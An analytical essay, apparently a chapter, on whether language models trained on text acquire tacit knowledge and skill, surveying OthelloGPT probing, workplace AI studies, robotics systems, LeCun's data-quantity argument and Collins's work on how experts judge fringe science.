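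The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It learned only to predict the next square in a list, and was not told that there was a board, that discs had colours or what the rules were. After training, its first choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also tried withholding from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so that Blockhead would have had no stored answers for those games. When tested on them, the model's first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

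They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first model's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read from an untrained model. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's activity until the probe read one disc as having changed colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves suited the altered board. Across 1,000 such cases, the model was wrong about which squares were legal by an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The model was evidently using something like a board to choose its moves.

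Later work has made the finding look both more solid and more limited. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, argued that the model tracks the board with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in a particular arrangement, rather than with the general rule a person would learn. Such rules can together be right nearly all the time without sharing a single mechanism of the kind Davies wanted.

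Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether the picture of the world that a model forms is coherent. They trained models on the turns that taxis take through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the street map implied by those turns included roads that do not exist, some of which passed over other roads. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of one model's routes that were valid fell from nearly all to about two thirds. They also found that an Othello model trained on random games had a coherent board, but one trained on human championship games did not, although most of its moves were legal.

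The championship result matters more for the argument about language, because a corpus is like the championship games. Players trying to win and writers trying to be read both leave most possible situations unexplored. None of these models learned from ordinary text, though. The nearest equivalent for language is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of text-only models. The models may have learned this from how often the names of neighbouring towns appear together in writing, and recovering the coordinates does not show how much the models rely on them.

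Even a perfect inner board would not determine what the model's symbols refer to. Two people could play Othello with cats and dogs in a field of 64 pens, swapping the animals according to the same rules. Their games would produce the same lists of squares, and a model trained on those lists would develop the same inner board. The model would have the game's structure but nothing to connect it to either discs or animals. The octopus is in the same position after it has worked out all the relations between its words.

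### Somebody's carton of milk

How much this matters depends on what the model is supposed to do with what it has learned. Suppose a woman comes home after a two-day power cut and asks the model about the milk in her fridge, and it tells her to throw it away. She knows which carton she means and can see and smell it, so her words supply the reference. For the advice to be good, the model has to respond reliably to the facts she mentions and leaves out, including in situations nobody has written about.

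The claim that a model can use people's unstated knowledge through language therefore requires only that it do so reliably, and the octopus argument does not refute this claim. Reliable use must extend beyond familiar questions. A model that only stored replies would fail someone who described an unusual fridge, so evidence about inner mechanisms is relevant. That evidence is encouraging for arithmetic and the locations of famous buildings, but thin for the common sense that person is relying on. If knowing how to take a hint or judge a situation consists in being able to do it, as Collins says of riding a bicycle, then reliable use could already count as know-how.

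The claim that the model knows the woman's milk has gone off is stronger. What is known must be true, and a sentence can't be true of the milk unless it is about the milk. Anyone who makes this claim about a text-only model therefore needs an account of reference. Mandelkern and Linzen's is the most promising, since it requires neither senses nor human ratings. On their account, the model's word "milk" may refer to milk. But no text in the corpus was about this particular carton, and the model can refer to it only through the woman's description.

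The model depends on her description, as the interactional expert on the telephone depended on the surgeon's. A robot clearing out the fridge would have no description, so it would have to connect the word "milk" with one of the cartons before any of its knowledge could help.

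## From talking about a skill to exercising it

The robot clearing out the fridge would also have to grip the carton without crushing it, while a model that only gives advice can leave the gripping to someone else. One of the stronger claims made for language models is that the knowledge they recover from text is enough for expert practice. Fluent talk about surgery would not establish this, because the claim is about contributory expertise, the ability to carry out a practice. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether such an ability consists in knowing facts.

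### The chess player who knows all the maxims

In a 1945 lecture and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing how" from "knowing that". He rejected the view that people act skilfully by first consulting a fact or rule and then applying it. One of his examples is a poor chess player who learns every maxim a better player can teach him. He can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which one matters in the position in front of him.

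Ryle argued that the view leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly, since a player can think of the wrong maxim or of the right one too late.
3. To consider a rule intelligently, the player must therefore first consider another rule, about which rule to consider.
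4. That step needs a further rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Ryle concluded that some actions are intelligent without any theorising beforehand. People who know how to play chess show it by playing well and by noticing and correcting their mistakes. He thought the same was true of reasoning, and borrowed an example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. He lacks the ability to draw the conclusion, and learning more facts won't give it to him.

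In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that the regress depends on two assumptions that are never true together. The first is that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. This holds only for intentional actions, which exclude processes like digestion. The second is that whoever uses knowledge of a fact must first contemplate it. But people open doors using their knowledge that turning the knob works, without stopping to think about it. The second assumption may be true if "contemplating" a fact means something that happens automatically, but then contemplating is no more intentional than digestion, so it requires no know-how and the regress stops.

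Stanley and Williamson proposed that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way is a way for her to ride one, and she grasps this fact practically. They compare this to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, but doesn't realise that they are his own. When he does realise, he grasps the same fact in a different way and reaches for water. Their account allows that a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play. John Koethe objected that grasping a fact "practically" sounds very much like already having the know-how, so the account may assume what it was meant to explain.

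If a system with no body could describe swimming perfectly, Ryle would say it had shown that it knows how to describe swimming. Stanley and Williamson would say it knows many facts about swimming, but that the description doesn't show that it grasps any of them practically. Neither view lets us infer the skill of swimming from the description alone.

Skills that people exercise in words are a more promising case than skills like swimming, which text can only describe. A corpus can contain both advice on calming angry customers and transcripts of support agents calming them. Training a model to predict what a good agent typed next is therefore close to training it to exercise the skill itself.

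### What the best agents typed

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who used text chat to answer small American businesses' questions about their software. Many agents received a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's technical documents. They could edit or ignore its suggestions.

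The researchers compared how each agent's work changed after the tool arrived with the work of agents who didn't have it in the same months. On average, agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the tool. In their November 2024 manuscript, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 36% gain for the least skilled fifth of agents and no significant change for the most skilled fifth, whose work fell slightly in quality. Agents with the tool and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. Managers chose who got the tool first, so the comparison wasn't random, though the results of a small pilot with random assignment were in the same direction.

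The tool's training suggests how it could have passed on skills that nobody had stated. The AI company used past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Suppose a customer writes that she can't log in. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, because a wrong diagnosis wastes more time than a question does. They may never have put this into words. But if questions come early in the chats that end well, a model trained on those chats will be more likely to suggest a question at that point. A novice sends the suggested question and sees that it works. *Generative AI at Work* said in an earlier abstract that the model spreads "the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers".

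Novices could also have gained because the tool saved them typing, improved their English and found documents for them. Outages help to separate these explanations. After several months with the tool, agents finished chats faster during outages than they had before they received it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. These agents seem to have learned something from the tool, although outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual. The messages of low-skilled and high-skilled agents also became more alike, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because a change in customers' questions could have the same effect.

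The tool worked only with words, but it had been tuned. It learned from the labels which replies had succeeded, and the company also trained it to prefer helpful and sympathetic ones. Ordinary web text rarely records results in this way.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a larger randomised test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Their assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Customer-service agents with access worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker agents gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents followed the suggestions less than others, so Ni and colleagues doubt that they relied too much on the assistant. The researchers think it disrupted how these agents handled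 several chats at once.

So weaker agents may have learned more from the assistant about conducting a chat than about fixing a problem. In the American study, the least skilled agents also solved a larger share of their cases, which is better evidence that they learned some diagnostic skill from the assistant.

### Asking a model what the experts do

In these studies the model gave suggestions but no general account of good practice, so the skill remained in the model. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write such an account. They used excerpts from online maths lessons for young children. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step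 account of how the tutors choose a reply.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 excerpts with both replies and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths read one of several accounts, or none, and replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, each out of ten. The table shows how far the experts' replies outscored the novices'.

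| Guidance the novices read | Experts' average lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The account from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, written without excerpts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account from excerpts, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's account from excerpts, with no limit | −0.09 |

The last account closed the gap and did significantly better than the one from the interviews. We would expect this result if the experts' replies contained knowledge that the experts could not report. The method also avoids the problem that made the expert systems of the 1980s fail, because nobody has to dictate rules to an engineer.

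But the advantage over the interview account came from more caring replies, with no reliable difference in how useful they were. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps was to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies by novices who had read the steps began with something like "Good try". The experts probably knew that children like encouragement, and their account included it, but only as one item in long lists of possible strategies and intentions, which a beginner would find hard to use after a short read. The account's weaker result may therefore be due more to its format than to the experts being unable to put their knowledge into words.

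Another comparison gives better evidence that GPT-4o had extracted something specific to teaching maths. Cho and colleagues had it write replies guided either by the steps it had drawn from the experts or by general advice from two college websites. The steps led to more useful replies, though the replies based on general advice were at least as caring.

All of these results depend on GPT-4o's scores. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample, and their ranking of the replies correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o also rated its own guided replies above those of the experts it had learned from, which could mean that its scores favored a pleasant style. No child read the replies, so nobody knows which would have helped. GPT-4o is also not a text-only model, although the excerpts it learned from here were text.

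Another way to collect knowledge that nobody has written down is to ask people for it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that questions a company's staff one after another about an undocumented table of data. In 864 simulations, with other language models playing the staff, the program recovered everything 94.9% of the time. The simulated staff's knowledge was already in words, and they had no skills they couldn't describe, so the result concerns relational tacit knowledge at most.

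### Eight weeks at the bench

Tutors and support agents can do their whole job in text, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks over eight weeks without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

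The main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The trial found no benefit, but nine successes are too few to rule one out. At such low completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with a moderate harm, no effect or a large benefit. People with models tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

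Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some practical knowledge better than written exchanges. This fits Collins's account of somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in a trained body, and video demonstrations don't require a teacher in the room.

Not every failure was due to missing tacit knowledge, though. In one task the models often got technical specifications wrong, which people can easily put into words. The researchers had expected another task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it turned out to be much easier, even without models. Novices may also have failed to notice what was going wrong, or not known what to ask. In that case a model could have given the right answer if they had asked the right question.

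The trial shows that the models' strong scores on written biology tests were a poor guide to how much they would help a beginner. It doesn't isolate text as a source of skill, because the models had also trained on images and 60% of the people with access to them uploaded pictures. It also doesn't measure how much later models could help.

### What a robot gets from language

A novice in a laboratory at least arrives with hands that can pick things up. A robot needs to be trained even for that, so engineers have had to decide which parts of a skill language can supply. Google's SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues described in 2022, divided the work clearly. PaLM, a text-only model, judged which of the robot's existing skills would be a useful next step. A second program, trained on the robot's own attempts, estimated whether each skill would succeed in the current situation, or in other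 words what the scene afforded. The system multiplied the two estimates and carried out the skill with the highest score:

score = p(useful next step | request) × p(success | situation)

When someone says they have spilled a drink, PaLM gives a high score to finding a sponge, and the second program lowers the score of picking one up if none is within reach. In a test of 101 requests, the system chose a suitable plan for 84% and carried it out successfully for 74%. The system learned from text that a spill calls for a sponge and learned to grasp one through robot training.

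Planning can also fail when the model doesn't have to control the robot's motors. In *Butter-Bench* (October 2025), the company Andon Labs had models use simple commands to direct a robot vacuum cleaner through errands involved in delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with multi-stage routes and social understanding. One errand was to wait until the person confirmed that they had taken the butter. Extra training in reasoning about physical scenes did not improve the score.

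These were general models from 2025 that relied on camera images, so they may have misread the scene rather than lacked the knowledge. But their failures still count against the idea that language provides everything a skill requires except the movements.

Many newer systems use a single network for both parts, which makes it harder to tell where an ability came from. Google DeepMind trained one of the first, RT-2 (2023), on web text and pictures as well as records of robots at work. RT-2 could respond sensibly to objects and requests not found in the robot records, but its developers reported that the web material had not taught it any new movements.

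In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested the question more directly with a household robot system called π0.5. It trained several versions, each without a different source of data. The version trained without data from other robots did worse in all the tests. Leaving out the web data, mostly pictures with text about them, hurt performance mainly when someone asked for a kind of object the system had never handled. The comparison probably understates the web data's contribution, because every version started from a model that had already learned from pictures and text. It also doesn't show how much of that contribution came from the text rather than the pictures.

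The company's later system, π*0.6 (November 2025), improved by practising. The robot attempted tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, people stepped in to correct it, and training reinforced the actions that had worked. The company reports that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures on them. Ryle thought people learn skills mainly in this way, through practice, example and correction.

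### Who loses when a model knows the textbook

Some economists think the difference between written knowledge and practised skill is already affecting who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

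Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind that people write down and schools teach, while making the tacit knowledge of experienced staff more valuable. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. The study found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that involve codified knowledge, and that employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that involve tacit knowledge. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and warn that it does not establish that AI caused these differences.

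The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the study of support agents, which Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote, where the tool apparently gave novices some of the best agents' tacit skill but helped experienced agents almost not at all. If models generally did this, they would make experience less valuable. Yet customer service is one of the occupations that SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, uses to illustrate the gap. Older workers' employment there stayed fairly stable or grew while young workers lost ground. A firm that needs fewer agents may stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, which would hurt young workers most, whichever kind of knowledge the model had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring.

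Remote work is a rival explanation that involves tacit knowledge but not AI. New employees learn much of their job by watching and overhearing colleagues and asking them small questions. If those colleagues are at home, a beginner costs more to train, and employers may prefer people who already know the work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that can be done from home, so both explanations predict that young workers will lose out in much the same occupations. The researchers found that the gap remained after accounting for remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, a measure of which occupations can be done from home does not show how much help beginners received.

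According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap does shrink when they account for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduate jobs, or that AI is hurting them by replacing what graduates learned in their courses.

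Employment figures also reflect what managers believe about AI, which may differ from what it can do. A more direct test would compare jobs where experienced workers leave a full written record of their work, as support agents do, with jobs where they leave almost none. If models replace only codified knowledge, experience should keep its value in both. If models can learn skills from records of people exercising them, experience should lose value first in the jobs with full records.

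## What written text leaves out

Jobs that leave almost no written record challenge the second of the stronger claims, that text records all human understanding. So does the fact that nobody in 1971 could learn to build a TEA laser from the literature. A defender can answer that later publications supplied the missing information about the laser, and that readers can infer much that no writer states. An omission therefore counts against the claim only if other writing does not make up for it. Critics say that some knowledge is not linguistic at all, that some is shared only in conversation within small groups, and that many communities write very little.

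### A score, a recording and a pianist

The best-known case that the problem lies in language itself is *AI and the limits of language* (2022), by Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta.

1. Language is only one way of representing knowledge. It is good at separate things, their properties and the relations between them, at a high level of abstraction.
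2. Images, maps, recordings and trained skills hold other knowledge, much of which language can express only with difficulty or not at all.
3. People understand what others say by drawing on this non-linguistic knowledge.
4. A system trained on language alone gets only the knowledge that language passes on.

They conclude that the understanding of such a system will stay shallow, even if it trains "until the heat death of the universe".

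They argue that language handles some things badly, such as irregular shapes, the brushwork of a painting and the movements needed to surf a wave. Reading a score is different from hearing the music, and both are different from being able to play it. Pictures have limits too, since nobody can draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". They reuse Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen for the third premise, because readers understand it only by already knowing about boxes and pens.

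The first two premises alone refute the claim that text records everything. Someone could read every essay about a painting and still be unable to tell it from a good copy, because the essays don't record the differences between the two, and more essays of the same kind would not help.

The conclusion about shallowness depends on the fourth premise, which is less secure. Browning and LeCun observe that an isolated sentence conveys little, but a model trains on billions of connected sentences. They accept that it picks up background knowledge from the surrounding text, and they describe what a neural network learns as a kind of know-how, not a list of sentences. So a network might learn something nonlinguistic from language, as the small model trained on lists of Othello moves formed something like a board.

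Some of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that language models could explain long division without being able to do it, and could remember only about a paragraph. 林 reports in *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水* that Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a New York debate in December 2025 that models had by then beaten people in difficult mathematics and physics contests. Their success shows that people can't infer the limits of text from the failures of one generation of models. It doesn't show what text alone can teach, because those systems had also practised on problems.

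### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun has kept to his conclusion but changed the emphasis of the argument. He now runs AMI Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to develop an alternative to language models, so he has a stake in the outcome. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because they can't predict the results of their actions. He wants systems to learn what he calls a world model, which takes a state of the world and an action and predicts what comes next:

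next state = f(current state, action)

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why language models don't simply learn from video what text leaves out. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, where most details are unpredictable. Some developers cut video into small squares and treat them like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well. His method, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), leaves out the unpredictable details and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next.

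If LeCun is right, adding video to a language model is not enough, because how a model learns matters as well as what it learns from. That weakens the case for blaming text, since when a system trained on words and pictures fails at a physical task, the cause may be how it learned from both.

LeCun also stresses what people learn by acting. Babies of about eight months repeatedly throw toys off a high chair and watch them fall, and by ten months they expect objects to fall. But he also mentions astronomers, who can predict where a planet will go without being able to push it. A corpus is full of reports of what happened when somebody dropped, heated or mixed something, so a model that only reads can still learn from other people's experiments. But it can't choose the next experiment, as a baby can by letting go of a spoon to see whether it falls, so it depends on somebody having written about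 a similar case.

### Four years of looking

LeCun often supports his position with a calculation about quantities of data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the steps. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second.

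Text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 = 60 to 90 trillion bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 115 trillion bytes

LeCun rounds both to 100 trillion. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The result depends heavily on how much data the optic nerves carry, and LeCun has used several figures. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes a 2023 version about a two-year-old, in which two million nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes another, in which the total is one million bytes a second.

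| Bytes per second | Age of child | Child's total (trillion bytes) | Text (trillion bytes) | Child's total divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | 630 | 20 | about 30 |
| 2 million | 4 | 115 | 60 to 90 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 1 million | 4 | 58 | 100 | 0.6 |

Some estimates of the optic nerve's capacity are lower, at one to ten million bits (about 0.13 to 1.3 million bytes) a second. At those rates, the child would receive between 7 and 72 trillion bytes, which is at most about as much as the text and possibly far less.

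Even an exact byte count would measure only how much data a channel carries, not how much the receiver learns from it. Someone who stares at a closed fridge for an hour takes in about seven billion bytes, at LeCun's rate of two million a second, without learning that the milk inside is off. They could learn it from the sentence "The milk is off", which takes up 15 bytes.

LeCun replies that there is more to learn from video because it repeats itself, and the repetition reveals how the world is structured. A child sees thousands of objects fall and can learn what they have in common. This is reasonable, but it makes the total amount of data irrelevant. A source's value then depends on which regularities it contains and whether the learner can find them, and text has regularities too.

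Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency* supposes that a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day over four years. This comes to about 105 million words, which the paper treats as far too high. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is about 190,000 times as large, if a token is roughly a word. Children therefore learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a model gets. Their other experience may make up the difference, or they may be better at learning. Brown replied in New York that slow learning does not prevent a system from eventually overtaking people, as AlphaGo did at the board game Go.

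People born blind are a better test of the argument than any of these totals. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a fair comparison would include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images current models train on. A child born blind receives none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation and can still develop human-level intelligence, so that intelligence can't require 100 trillion bytes of visual data. Blind children still touch, hear and move about, so they aren't evidence that words alone are enough, but they do show that the amount of sensory data is a poor predictor of what a person ends up understanding.

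### Ten physicists decline to read a paper

Some knowledge is linguistic but is never written down. In late 2010, a university physicist sent Collins an article arguing that LIGO could not detect gravitational waves. LIGO's light travels through a vacuum, and he maintained that a wave would have an effect only if the light travelled through a material such as glass. If he was right, the designers of a billion-dollar programme had made a fatal mistake at the start.

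*Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) uses an article from a journal called *Progress in Physics* to compare what experts and outsiders can draw on when they judge claims like the one it made. The article looked competent, and one physicist told Collins, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." According to an earlier version of the paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins sent the article to twelve gravitational-wave physicists, calling its author "John Clapham", and ten replied. None had come across it before, only two had heard of the journal and only one had heard of the author. None intended to study it further.

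Only one of them, a senior theorist, thought he could dismiss the article on purely technical grounds. He relied on calculations he had done years earlier, which Collins points out rested on assumptions that Clapham was disputing. From the replies and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight reasons for ignoring the article. For each reason, the right-hand column below lists what a model might find in published work.

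| Reason for ignoring the article | Evidence in publications |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Which journals the field cites |
| Something about its style | The style, but not how physicists react to it |
| They had never heard of the journal | How rarely the field cites it |
| They had never heard of the author | How rarely the field cites him |
| They had never come across this article or similar ones by him | The lack of replies |
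| He had accomplished little in science | His publications, but not how much is enough |
| The same few authors wrote for the journal and cited one another | The citations, which a program can count |
| Attacks on relativity were long out of date | When physicists stopped answering them |

Collins thinks outsiders could make little use of these reasons. Although he had spent decades among the physicists, the only reason he could apply with confidence was that attacks on relativity were out of date. He had never heard of the journal either, but he couldn't conclude anything from that because he didn't know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

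A model trained on a large part of the physics literature has had the chance to learn which journals and authors respected papers cite. It could also learn from arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before publication. Clapham had posted more than fifty there, and the latest forty were all in "general physics", a category to which moderators send work they doubt. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources.

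They object that physicists would not want to replace their judgement with such statistics, because the statistics would rule out every radical idea from the start. But the ten physicists ruled this idea out without checking it. One had about 800 unread papers in a folder and said that anything that looked incorrect didn't make the cut. Others admitted they might be missing an unknown Einstein. A model that learned to ignore the same papers would run the same risk.

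The model has more difficulty interpreting silence. Collins and Thorne note that other scientists hardly ever cite most published papers, so a lack of citations doesn't distinguish an article that experts reject from an ordinary one that few people needed. For example, physicists ignored an unorthodox idea that Joseph Weber published in 1996. His earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had started the whole search for them, although his colleagues eventually rejected those claims. Because of his reputation, they had published refutations of two of his later unorthodox ideas, but nobody replied to the 1996 one. A reader could notice the lack of replies but would have to guess the reason.

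The written record can also make a settled question look open. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, declined to provide a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. He urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about the drug's dangers. The literature existed, but Collins reports that mainstream scientists had virtually no disagreement about short treatments for pregnant women. Only a few outsiders were still disputing the matter.

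This is good evidence that publications alone can mislead a newcomer about what a field believes, but weaker evidence that text could never convey those beliefs. Collins suggests that outsiders would judge better if somebody told them which criteria experts use, and he has put some of that knowledge into text by publishing his eight reasons. He has not settled how to apply them. For example, one of the physicists observed that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did.

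### A chatbot with ten fringe papers

Collins has since worked with two physicists and others to show what happens when a model draws its answers from fringe papers. The physicists chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant from viXra, a server that accepts work arXiv would reject. This took them about ten hours for each subject. Their colleagues then attached each set of papers to a custom version of ChatGPT, without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1. They instructed each version to treat its ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that led back to viXra.

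The two physicists gave ordinary ChatGPT's answers to the eleven questions an average of just under 8 out of 10. The fringe versions answered the same questions, and one of them averaged 1.4 on the six about gravitational waves. When asked whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves, for example, it answered that it had, but described them as waves in the vacuum or in the strength of the gravitational field, and denied that they were ripples in spacetime. The other fringe version claimed that the fine-structure constant could be calculated from a number used to describe crystals, and both physicists gave this answer zero.

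The answers were fluent, and the team members who were not physicists could not have told the good ones from the bad. That is a practical danger, since anyone could set up such a system in a couple of days. But the experiment reveals little about whether a model can recognise fringe science, because it was instructed not to try. A person told to answer only from ten fringe papers would also give bad answers. Ordinary ChatGPT, which is tuned and not text-only, gave answers consistent with mainstream physics on every question.

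A test closer to the study of the ten physicists would use a standard model with no such instructions. Researchers could give it Clapham's article and a sound article by an equally obscure author, leave out the journal names, and ask which was worth an afternoon's attention. They would need articles that nobody had yet discussed in print, because otherwise the model might only repeat someone else's judgment.

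### Languages that few people write

The gravitational-wave physicists publish in English, but many communities leave no comparable record. According to *Why AI Will Never Fully Capture Human Language*, an early-2020s Sapiens article by a linguistic anthropologist, people speak about 7,100 languages and write down only around half of them. Even a language with a writing system can have very little written text. At the time of the article, Mozilla's Common Voice project, which asks volunteers to donate voice recordings, covered 87 languages, or slightly more than 1% of the total.

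Speakers of some languages put their knowledge into words every day, but those words don't reach a corpus. This is the simplest objection to the claim that text records all human understanding, and it doesn't depend on any knowledge being impossible to put into words.

A model can still get some of this knowledge from other people's writing, because boxes are bigger than pens and milk goes off in the heat everywhere. Local customs are harder to learn this way. Suppose a community's elders tell a certain story only in winter and only to relatives, and nobody has written this down. If a visitor asks a model whether she may repeat the story to her friends, its answer has to rely on what outsiders have written about stories in general. The answer may well be that she can repeat it and should credit the storyteller. In Collins's terms, the missing rule is collective tacit knowledge.

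Transcribing the stories would not entirely solve the problem. Someone has to decide which dialect counts as standard and what to do about gestures and tone of voice. The Sapiens article explains that speakers of many Indigenous languages of North America regard a story as inseparable from the occasion on which it is told. Some Shoshone speakers in the United States have rejected a standard written form because they want each tribe to keep its own dialect. Anthropologists have also published sacred stories without the permission of the people they came from.

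The article does not test any model, so it does not show how much these gaps affect the answers people get. A good way to test this would be for members of such a community to write questions that any adult among them could answer, then judge the model's replies. They could put the same questions to outsiders who had read everything published about the community. If the model did as well as these readers but worse than members of the community, the gap would be in the published record rather than in the model's ability to use it.

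### Passing on what people have recorded

If models transmit recorded culture, gaps in the record matter. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies instead of thinking of them as intelligent agents. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a covering letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

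Language models compress the text they train on, much as a market price sums up a vast number of facts about who wants what and how hard it is to make. A buyer can act on the price without knowing any of those facts, but nobody can recover them from it. Farrell and colleagues describe models as similarly incomplete summaries of their training data. They expect a model to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. If so, a custom that only two writers mentioned may be nearly as hard for a model to use as one that nobody mentioned.

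This account is compatible with much of the argument about tacit knowledge. If a model passes on what letter writers knew about tact, including what they never stated, it transmits tacit knowledge, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The account conflicts more with the premise that what the model recovers is knowledge, because Farrell and colleagues say models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and only sample and generate text and images.

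The comparison with print suits a text-only model best. AlphaProof, unlike a printing press, had a program to check which of its proofs failed. Farrell and colleagues themselves point out that recent systems depend on stored text and images, but also on tens of thousands of people who rate answers and on users who have to know enough to ask for what they want.

### Filling the gaps

People who think these omissions are temporary usually point to another source of training data. Several of these sources would improve a model, but the improvement would not always support the claim about text.

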